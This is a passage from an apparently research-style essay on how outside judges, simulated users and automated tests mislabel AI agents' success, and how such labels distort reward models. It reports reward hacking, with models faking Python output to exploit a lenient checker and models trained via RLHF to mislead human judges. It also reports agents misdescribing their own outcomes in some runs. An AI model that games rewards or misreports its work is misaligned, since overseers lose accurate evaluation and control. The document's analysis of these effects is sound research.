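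A 2026 study of dialogues with recommender systems, which suggest things such as films to watch, shows what can happen without first-party verdicts. The researchers had 124 workers judge other people's conversations. For ratings of the user's satisfaction, the reliability of a single judge was only 0.30, but averaging about five judges raised it to 0.69. This is close to what the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If one judge has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ judges has reliability

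$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.30$ and $k = 5$, this gives 0.68. With 20 judges it gives 0.90, and it approaches 1 as the number of judges increases. These values can all be calculated without asking the user anything. If most people assume that a polite user is a satisfied one, the average of 20 judges will be a very consistent measure of politeness.

Reliability limits how valid the ratings can be. Under the usual assumption that judges' random errors are unrelated to the user's real satisfaction, the correlation between the ratings and real satisfaction can't exceed $\sqrt{r_k}$, which is about 0.55 for one judge and 0.83 for five. The true correlation could be anywhere below these limits, and we can't estimate it from this study because it had no verdicts from the users themselves.

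### How relevance and feelings differ from task success

An instructor's goal is partly private, like a feeling, but people usually make requests in order to be understood. On Grice's account, a speaker who says "put the mug near me" intends the listener to recognize what they want. Someone writing about a bad day may have no such intention, and may even be trying to hide how they feel. We should therefore expect outsiders to be better at judging success on a clear request than at labeling an author's emotions. Judging whether the instructor was satisfied is more like the task in the emotion studies, especially if the instructor says nothing after the agent finishes.

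Search is more similar to agent tasks, because the asker states a need and the outsider judges whether something meets it. But a wrong guess about the asker often matters less when judging relevance. A page about the causes of the 2008 recession could be relevant to a student, an investor and someone who is just curious, so an outsider who imagines the wrong person may still give the right label. An agent told to move a mug can leave it in only one place, so it may have to satisfy one reading of the instruction and fail another. Many agent tasks, though, are more like the closed searches, with a result that nearly everyone would recognize as correct.

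A misreading also affects search labels and agent labels differently. An outsider who misunderstands a search topic may still label many documents correctly, because some pages are relevant on any reading and others on none. An agent's episode often gets a single label, which is wrong if the episode succeeds under the judge's reading of the goal but fails under the instructor's, or the reverse. The asker and the outsider can also read the same search result, but someone judging a robot may have only a video from one angle, while the instructor was in the room.

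Finally, the outsiders in the most favorable search studies had a description that the asker had written to help someone else understand the request. In the Sheffield study, outsiders reached 79% agreement using descriptions of about 86 words, which included a statement of what would count as relevant. Instructors rarely give an agent that much detail, and they may leave out what determines whether it succeeded.

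## Judging agents given incomplete requests

Most benchmarks give an agent a carefully written task description. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed who asked for them, so a request could omit some of the original requirements or add new ones. Many coding benchmarks raise a similar problem because they use ordinary bug reports as instructions. In both cases, the label often comes from a checker written for something other than the exact request the agent received.

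### The same task in five wordings

*PersonaCUABench* has 74 tasks in 11 areas, such as travel and health. In 38 of them the agent looks for information on live websites, and in the other 36 it acts on copies of real sites, for example by ordering food or sending an email. Each area has four simulated users, 44 in all: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a busy person with a deadline. Nine models attempted every task five times, once in the original wording and once for each of the four users in its area.

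OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra plays all the users, each with a profile of 37 attributes. Its prompt describes the original instruction as a checklist of what would fully satisfy the person, and allows the model to leave out anything that person wouldn't think to mention. The agent can ask up to five questions.

Task completion is the share of the original task's requirements that the agent met. For information tasks, a model judge checks each requirement without reading the conversation. For action tasks, a program inspects the final state of the site and gives a single pass or fail. Average completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the users' own wording. Each model's score fell by between 28% and 45%. Completion was highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older adults' requests, at 0.402.

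The checker applies the original task's goal to every user, so this drop doesn't measure how much worse agents served them. In one case, an older user asked for a gym nearby without mentioning three businesses named in the original task. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user but met none of the checker's requirements.

To find out where agents lost points, Li and colleagues labeled whether each requirement was raised, engaged and met. A requirement was raised if the user stated it, clearly implied it or confirmed it when asked. It was engaged if the agent pursued it, addressed it or asked about it, even if the agent got it wrong. It was met if it passed the original task's check. They then assigned a main cause to each of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model did on the same task with its original wording.

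| Main cause of the lower score | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent engaged with what the user raised but missed at least one requirement | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements that the user never raised | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent didn't engage with a requirement the user raised | 2.1% |

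Li and colleagues conclude that most losses arise after the agent has heard the requirement. This is fair, but the 59.9% of these runs that count as engaged but not met can include mistakes in carrying out the request as well as misunderstandings of it. An agent might take "cheap" to mean under $200 when the user meant under $100, or it might understand the limit but fill in the wrong date.

The labels behind the table also vary in quality. Two human annotators labeled a sample of the same requirements, and Li and colleagues compared their answers with the model's using Cohen's kappa:

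$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For met, the annotators' kappas with the model were 0.72 and 0.75. For raised they were only 0.47 and 0.20. The annotator with the lower figure still agreed with the model 84.7% of the time, but the model marked most requirements as raised, so chance agreement was already about 81%. The split between the top two rows of the table depends on this shakier label.

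### Stops that the user asked for

Requested stops occurred in 138 runs (11.2%), all on action tasks, and made up 40% of the action-task runs that lost points. In one, an expert asked only for a draft reply to a message. The agent wrote the draft and didn't send it, and the checker recorded a failure because the original task was to send the reply. Requested stops account for 20.2% of experts' losses but only 3.5% of young adults'. A developer who relied on the checker would therefore underestimate how well agents serve cautious experts in particular.

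As in the freelancer case, the program tests for a goal that the user had changed. A human judge with only the original task description would probably make the same mistake.

The simulated users weren't consistent in how they rated these stops. One user gave five out of five to a model that stopped before sending the freelancer's offer, but gave two to another model that did the same, because the user still wanted the hire.

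### Comparing the judges

Li and colleagues compared the simulated users' ratings with those of an outside judge, a fresh copy of GPT-5.6-terra. The judge read the user's profile, the original instruction, the conversation and the agent's actions, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent had served the user. The simulated user also gave a rating from 1 to 5 when the agent delivered its answer. On action tasks that change a site, the user rated the run again after seeing what had changed.

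AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well such ratings separate successes from failures. If we pick one successful run and one failed run at random, AUC is the probability that the judge rated the successful one higher, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(R_{\text{pass}} > R_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(R_{\text{pass}} = R_{\text{fail}}).$$

Random ratings score 0.5, and a judge who rates every success above every failure scores 1.

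The two human annotators also rated 990 runs on 22 of the tasks. Li and colleagues measured agreement on these ratings with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Source of the rating | AUC on action tasks | Kappa with the two human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model judge | 0.56 | 0.52 and 0.60 |
| Simulated user, at delivery | 0.62 | 0.37 and 0.44 |
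| Simulated user, after seeing the site | 0.76 | 0.33 and 0.30 |

The two measures ranked the judges in opposite orders. The outside judge agreed most with the human annotators but was the worst at separating successes from failures. Li and colleagues note that the annotators and the outside judge both rate the outcome from outside the conversation. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human annotators, a common test, would have chosen the one that did worst against the checker.

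In the AUC figures, a run counts as a success only if it passes the original task's check, so correctly approving a requested stop lowers a judge's AUC. At least 138 of the 800 failed action runs were requested stops. A judge who rated these as highly as completed tasks, and rated every other failure lower, would have an AUC of at most about 0.91. Requested stops therefore explain only a small part of the outside judge's low score. That judge also did poorly on requests in the original wording, where the request and the checker match, with an AUC of 0.65.

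A likelier explanation is that the outside judge couldn't see the site's final state. Agents' final replies misdescribed the outcome in 26% of the action runs that lost points, so some of the judge's errors were probably about what happened rather than what the user wanted.

The simulated user's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.76 partly because the user adopted the checker's mistake. At delivery, the user considered the task done in 62% of the runs where the agent had stopped as asked. After seeing that the site hadn't changed, it considered the task done in only 7% of them, and its average rating for these runs fell from 3.69 to 1.86, below the 2.42 average for other failed runs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the user still holding the original instruction, which asks for the final step. The later ratings also cover fewer tasks, which makes the two AUCs harder to compare.

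*GAUGE* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in customer-service conversations. A model judge, a model playing the customer and a panel of three people all rated satisfaction, and none of their ratings correlated with a measure of task success that didn't use a language model. A judge can therefore match human raters and still rank agents wrongly by task success. A customer can be satisfied with a polite agent that failed to solve the problem, so this result doesn't show that the panel misunderstood what customers wanted.

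### How far to trust a simulated instructor

The simulated user stands in for the instructor. Its verdict carries more weight than an ordinary outsider's because it wrote the request. But it got its goal from someone else's task description, so it has no private knowledge of the intent behind anything the request leaves out. It also sees both the request and the original task when it rates the result, and it may rate against the wrong one.

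Using the same model as both user and outside judge ensures that differences between their ratings come from their roles and information, not their general ability. But the two also share biases. If GPT-5.6-terra tends to treat agents' reports as accurate, for example, both ratings will probably be too high when an agent misreports what it did.

The simulated user also invents details when an agent asks it a question. In 78% of its answers it added details that weren't in the task, and in 9% the details conflicted with the task. Li and colleagues tested the effect by requiring one agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting. On action tasks in the original wording, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five runs changed from pass to fail, and one from fail to pass. In those five failures, the simulated user had answered with a new constraint, such as a year that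 didn't match the site's data, and the agent had followed it. Real people also add details when they answer, but those details are part of what they want.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that normally uses a simulated customer. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more of the relevant information at the start, and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

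Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall scores by 18% of the rating scale. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, so we can't assume that a newer model like GPT-5.6-terra avoids these problems. But Li and colleagues let their users leave things out, which may have made the requests more realistic in that respect.

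The 451 people were also stand-ins, because Zhou and colleagues gave them the customer's goal. Their verdicts show how people given that goal react to the agent, but can't show what someone who really needed to change a flight would have accepted.

Simulated users can also represent some groups of real users less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's success rate also changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

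### Bug reports as incomplete requests

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark from 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. The instructor is the person who reported the issue. They don't judge the agent's work and may have had no part in writing the tests.

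OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to remove unfair tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. According to OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they rated the issue's text on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation |
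| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand the request without more information |

The developers had to imagine solving the issue without asking for clarification. They weren't allowed to read the discussion below the issue, because the agent wouldn't see it. They also answered a separate question about whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task rated 2 or 3 on either question.

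This process flagged 38.3% of tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for unfair tests. It removed 68.3% in total, including some with other problems. OpenAI admits this was probably overzealous. If the three developers had judged independently, each would have needed to flag only about 15% of issues as underspecified to produce the 38.3%.

The two problems often occur together. Vague issues affected 38.3% of tasks and unfair tests affected 61.1%, but only 68.3% had any serious problem, so at least $38.3 + 61.1 - 68.3 = 31.1\%$ had both. That is at least four-fifths of the tasks with vague issues. This makes sense, because a test usually accepts only some readings of a vague request.

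In one issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, someone noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" They may have wanted the setting to work, or just an explanation. The developers decided to phase the setting out. The test checks for a warning with the exact wording they chose in a later discussion, which no agent could have worked out from the issue.

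The developers who reviewed these tasks were outsiders, and they judged whether an outsider could understand each issue. Nobody asked the people who wrote the issues what they meant, so a rating of 1 means that a sensible interpretation exists, but the reporter may have meant something else.

### What the later audits found

Many faulty tasks got through this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the remaining 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected valid solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

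The audit covered tasks that a strong model had failed, so the rate of problems is probably lower in the benchmark as a whole. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

In one task with narrow tests, a user of the code-checking tool pylint wanted its diagrams to show the types written in the code. The request is quite clear, but the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the user never mentioned, so a solution that produces the right diagrams fails if it gives the function another name. A better understanding of the user wouldn't fix this defect in the test.

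In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent gets an issue about one missing solution to an equation, but the tests also cover two other issues because they come from a fix that dealt with all three. Agents often fixed the issue they were given and failed because of the other two.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. It also renames the "wide tests" category "underspecified prompts". Both names describe the same mismatch, but the new one places the fault in the request rather than the tests. Which of the two is at fault depends on whose intention counts. If the instructor is the person who reported the missing solution, the request was clear and the tests were wrong,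 but if it is the project, which wanted all three problems fixed, the tests were right and the request was incomplete.

OpenAI explains that issues and fixes often don't form a self-contained task because they came out of long exchanges between project maintainers and contributors. Like the overhearers described earlier, the agent and the auditors missed the conversation in which the participants settled what they meant.

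Passing such a test doesn't prove that the agent understood the request either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests check for a setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. It passed because it already knew how the project had solved the problem.

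### Would the project accept the work?

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

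Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests, and maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

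This adjustment may be slightly too generous to the agents. Let $q$ be the share of patches that deserve to be accepted, and let $f$ be the share of bad patches that maintainers accept anyway. If they accept 68% of good patches, the adjusted rate is

$$\frac{0.68\,q + f(1-q)}{0.68} = q + \frac{f(1-q)}{0.68},$$

which equals $q$ only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. The formula also assumes that all the human patches were good and that maintainers treated good AI patches the same way.

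The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it. METR says that its results don't show a basic limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems.

The maintainers know the project well and decide what it accepts, but they usually aren't the people who reported the issues. METR asked them to give one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions. A patch with poor code may still do exactly what the reporter wanted. Breaking other code is a real failure, but an agent can do it even when it understands the issue perfectly. Only the first reason could reflect misread intent, and it also covers ordinary bugs. We therefore can't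 infer from the 24.2-point gap how often agents misunderstood the reporter, or how often the tests failed to reflect what the reporter wanted.

METR and OpenAI also seem to disagree about how often tests reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's engineers found narrow tests in more than a third of the tasks they audited. At least some of this difference comes from the samples, since OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR also judged patches, while OpenAI judged tests, and a test could reject valid solutions even if the patches that actually failed it were bad.

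### Evaluators trained on real coding sessions

Developers can also look at what happens to an agent's code after a real session. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 conversations between people and coding agents on the OpenHands platform. They divided these into about 152,000 segments, each beginning with a user's message and ending when the agent says it has finished.

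They used two signs of success, which were whether the project accepted the set of changes that the segment contributed to, and code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final accepted version. Only 6% of segments had an acceptance label, and only 4% had a survival label.

Both signs are stand-ins for the instructor's verdict. They are based on what real users and reviewers did with the code, but nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted. Someone might keep code that differs from what they asked for because it turned out to be useful, so survival is closer to a measure of endorsement than of whether the code met the intended goal. Users might also change their minds and replace code that did exactly what they asked.

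Wang and colleagues trained reward models, which they call critics, to predict these outcomes. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks with automated tests did no better than chance on real sessions, with an AUC of 0.48 for acceptance and 0.45 for survival. The best critics trained on real sessions reached 0.64 and 0.69. Some others trained on real sessions were barely better than chance, so the training method also mattered.

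The paper concludes that passing tests is poorly aligned with real outcomes. This may be right, but the benchmark-trained critic also did poorly on benchmarks. On SWE-bench problems that agents sometimes solved, the attempt it picked out of eight passed the tests 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. It was trained on only 4,238 runs, while the other critics also had about 150,000 segments from real sessions. Too little training data may therefore partly explain its failure on real sessions.

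The best critic's choices passed 73.8% of the time. This critic had learned to predict survival along with 24 features of each segment, such as whether the agent had skipped testing. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as an outside observer, had labeled these features. It could also read any reply the user sent after the agent finished, so it sometimes had direct evidence of intent, such as "That's not what I meant".

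One of these features is a misunderstood intention, which o3 had to distinguish from a correction, where the agent had the right goal but got the details wrong. The table shows how much the success rate changed when o3 flagged a problem. Success in real sessions depends on what happened to the code, while success on SWE-bench means passing the tests.

| Problem flagged by o3 | Real sessions | SWE-bench |
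|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the user's intention | −5 points | −25 points |
| The agent didn't study the existing code enough | −4 points | −15 points |
| The agent left the work incomplete | +1 point, not significant | −21 points |
| The agent didn't test enough | −1 point, not significant | −21 points |
| The user asked to remove or undo the work | −13 points | No users to ask |

Misunderstanding the instructor was one of the few problems linked to failure in both tests and real sessions. Incomplete work strongly predicted failed tests but was almost unrelated to what happened to real code, perhaps because the instructor can ask the agent to finish it in the next message. In real sessions, the strongest warning sign was the instructor's own request to undo the work.

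Wang and colleagues didn't check o3's labels against what users said they had meant. They also told o3 not to flag a problem when it was unsure, so it probably missed many misunderstandings in sessions where the user never replied.

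## What misread intent does to a reward model

Wrong labels distort test scores, and training on them can change what the agent does. The damage depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but often more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern, because a reward model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were part of the task.

### Random slips and shared misreadings

Suppose 70% of instructors mean A by some phrase, 30% mean B, and the agent always does A. Nothing in the record shows which kind of instructor is speaking. Each judge independently reads the phrase as A with probability 0.8, and marks success if so. One judge's label then matches the instructor's own verdict with probability

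$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

If a majority of $n$ judges reads A with probability $q_n$, the majority's label matches with probability $0.3 + 0.4\,q_n$. Adding judges raises this probability, but never above 0.7.

Judges could know exactly what each instructor meant but still press the wrong key 20% of the time. In the table, agreement is the chance that two separate panels of the same size give the same label.

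| Judges per label | Agreement between panels, in both cases | Labels matching the instructor, if judges slip at random | Labels matching the instructor, if judges guess the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 81% | 89.6% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 89% | 94.2% | 67.7% |
| 11 | 98% | 98.8% | 69.5% |

Agreement is identical in the two cases, so a developer who measures only agreement can't tell which kind of judge they have. For the instructors who meant B, adding judges also lowers the share of episodes labeled correctly, from 20% with one judge to 6% with a majority vote of five.

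Collecting more episodes doesn't fix this either. With random slips, a behavior that truly succeeds at rate $s$ earns success labels at rate $0.2 + 0.6s$. More data gives a more precise estimate of that rate, and better behaviors still score higher. With misreadings, even unlimited data would teach the reward model that doing A succeeds 80% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Replacing the individual labels with the majority vote of five judges would make the error worse, raising the learned figure to 94%.

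Experiments mostly support the idea that training can tolerate random error, though how much varies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, such as those from a program that compares a model's answer with an answer key. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

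*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found something similar for reward models trained on people's preferences. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and reward models trained on their individual labels, including conflicting ones, still did well on pairs where all three agreed. The annotators could have misread the intent in the same way on some of those pairs.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn a bias that pushes labels in one direction, affects some prompts more than others, and is shared by many raters. The paper is about biases caused by the raters' own condition, but a shared misreading of "near me" has all three properties.

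### How much judges' mistakes overlap

Real panels usually fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges make mistakes on the same items. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $n$ judges carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

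independent ones. Their main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. In the A-or-B example the correlation works out at 0.32, so even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about three. (Hossain and colleagues caution that this number summarizes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.)

More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, because errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within the same company (0.40).

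*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. Both projects count errors against reference labels, so they would miss any misreading that the judges share with the people who wrote the labels.

### Comparisons that leave out the judge's reading

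A further problem is that many reward models learn from comparisons between two behaviors, which record the one the judge preferred but usually not what the judge thought the request meant. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's answer but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The judge's reading of the request is one example.

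They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ends up ranking behaviors by their Borda count, a method of scoring candidates in elections. Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers behavior $a$ to behavior $b$, with $p(a,a) = \tfrac12$. With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs from a set of behaviors $\mathcal{A}$, the model puts $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher value of

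$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Suppose 60% of judges read a request as A and 40% as B. Each judge values acting on their own reading at 1, acting on the other reading at 0, and asking the instructor which they meant at 0.9, because asking takes a little time. Judges make no errors when they compare these options.

| Behavior | Value if the judge reads A | Value if the judge reads B | Average value | Borda count | Learned score |
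|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Do B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 | −0.27 |

Asking has by far the highest average value, but the reward model ranks doing A first. The 60% of judges who read the instruction as A prefer doing A to asking by 0.1, while the 40% who read it as B prefer asking to doing A by 0.9. A comparison records which behavior a judge preferred but not by how much, so doing A wins 60 to 40, and an agent trained on the model's scores would learn not to ask.

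No algorithm that uses only the judges' comparisons can fix this. If asking were worth 0.5 instead of 0.9, every judge would give the same answers, but doing A would have the highest average value, so the algorithm can't be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify the behavior with the highest average value.

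The example depends on judges always making the same choice between two options. People often vary their choices when the options are close, and their inconsistency shows how small the difference is. If judges were still certain about the large differences but chose their own reading over asking less than seven-eighths of the time, asking would rank first, so some randomness in the labels would improve the result.

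Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every behavior, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Random slips can meet this condition, but a misreading doesn't, because it raises the value of one action, lowers the value of another, and leaves the value of asking for clarification unchanged.

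Their experiment with real data used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

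Annotators can create the same mixture by accident if they interpret their instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators may share the same values and still disagree about what "helpful" means. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as text formatting when the training data mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences.

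Labeling projects may undervalue clarifying questions for another reason. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chatbots rarely ask them because annotators who see only the next reply prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a question whose benefit comes later. In the Playhouse, the training setup itself discouraged questions, because the agent practiced with recordings of human setters, who couldn't answer.

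### An argument for outside labels, and where judges go wrong

None of this proves that developers shouldn't train on third-party labels. A developer could defend the practice like this:

1. Judges usually recover the instructor's goal.
2. When they don't, their mistakes don't depend on what the agent did, so the mistakes behave like random noise.
3. Labels that are good enough to rank agents are good enough to optimize against.

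An agent trained on such labels should therefore learn to do what instructors want.

Judges usually recover the instructor's goal, but their misreadings cluster in incomplete requests. Outsiders in the Sheffield search study matched the asker on 79% of pages, and many requests to agents are clearer than a search topic. Suppose 90% of requests are clear and judges always label them correctly, while the other 10% resemble the A-or-B example. Overall, 96% of labels from single judges will match the instructor's verdict. On the incomplete requests, however, the labels carry no information about which instructors the agent satisfied, because judges mark success 80% of the time whether the instructor meant A or B. The reward model will learn the task well from the clear requests, and from the others it will learn how judges tend to read an ambiguous phrase.

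### Mistakes that depend on what the agent does

The claim that mistakes don't depend on the agent's behavior is harder to defend. In the A-or-B example, the agent's behavior doesn't affect the judge's reading, but it does affect how many labels are wrong. The error rate is 38% if the agent does A and zero if it finds an action that satisfies both readings.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the program that checked the answers. When the errors were random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as they would have been without the errors. When the program wrongly rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and then improved as usual.

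Accepting wrong answers did much more damage. One version of the program accepted answers close to the right one, much as a lenient judge accepts a mug three metres away. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost every attempt earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy leveled off lower than it would have with correct checking.

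Another version accepted anything that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something resembling Python code and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct checking. Few of the model's early answers triggered the error, so an audit before training would have found a low error rate.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also found in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward right ones. They held total error constant and varied the balance between these two kinds. They also varied how closely the reward followed the model's own most common answer. When the reward followed it closely, learning improved if that answer was right, but the mistake was reinforced if it was wrong. Something similar could happen if a model judge and an agent from the same family interpret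 "near me" the same way.

Errors tied to behavior aren't always worse than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on preference labels with artificial errors, some of which depended on features of the movement. In some settings, the movement-related errors seriously weakened a method designed to filter out bad labels. But in one walking task, the method performed better with errors linked to how much force the robot used than with the same number of random errors.

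Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Most of this evidence comes from math problems and automatic checkers, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They found no training studies in which a checker judged long tasks carried out by agents. We can therefore only infer that misread intent behaves like these artificial errors, but the inference is plausible because an agent can easily learn to repeat an action that judges are too lenient about.

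### Why a good ranking isn't enough

Search systems kept almost the same ranking when researchers changed the judges, and the Playhouse team's annotators ranked agents much as live setters did. These results don't show that such labels are safe to train on, because a ranking only compares existing behaviors, while training searches for new ones that score higher.

Suppose 70% of instructors who say "near me" would be happy with the mug anywhere in their part of the room, and 30% want it within reach. Judges lean more heavily toward the likelier reading, and 90% of them accept anywhere in that part of the room. The agent can try to hand the mug over, which satisfies everyone but fails 15% of the time because the agent drops it. Or it can leave the mug on the far table, which it almost always manages. (The numbers are invented.)

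| | Hand the mug over | Leave it on the far table |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent manages it | 85% | 99% |
| Instructors satisfied | 85% | 69% |
| Judges who mark success | 85% | 89% |
| Labels that differ from the instructor's verdict | 0% | 34% |

If every existing agent hands the mug over and they differ only in how often they drop it, the judges label every attempt correctly. Their labels rank the agents in the right order, and a developer who checks them against instructors' own verdicts finds no mistakes. During training, the agent eventually tries leaving the mug on the far table. This earns a slightly higher reward on average, so the agent starts to do it more often. By the end of training, judged success has risen by four percentage points, real success has fallen by sixteen, and a third of the labels are wrong, although the judges haven't changed.

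Training has moved the agent toward the behavior because judges misread it. Any behavior's score is its true value plus the judges' error, so an algorithm that searches for high scores will find behaviors that the judges greatly overrate as well as behaviors with high true value. The agent doesn't need to understand the judges or intend to fool them.

The effect has a threshold. The far table wins only if more than about 86% of judges are lenient. Similarly, in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when a keyword earned the false reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

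If judges were split 70 to 30, like the instructors, the far table would score 0.69 and the agent would keep handing the mug over. Disagreement among judges is useful here because it mirrors disagreement among instructors, but a majority vote removes it. A majority of eleven judges drawn from the same population would accept the mug on the far table about 92% of the time, which would raise the far table's score to 0.91 and bring the problem back. So a developer who added judges and took a majority vote to make the labels more reliable could make the reward worse.

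Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed a similar gap with human judges. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards from models of human judgment or, for programs, from a stand-in for how people check code. They then asked people to judge the results within three to ten minutes.

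| | Question answering, reward trained on general preferences | Question answering, reward trained on this task | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

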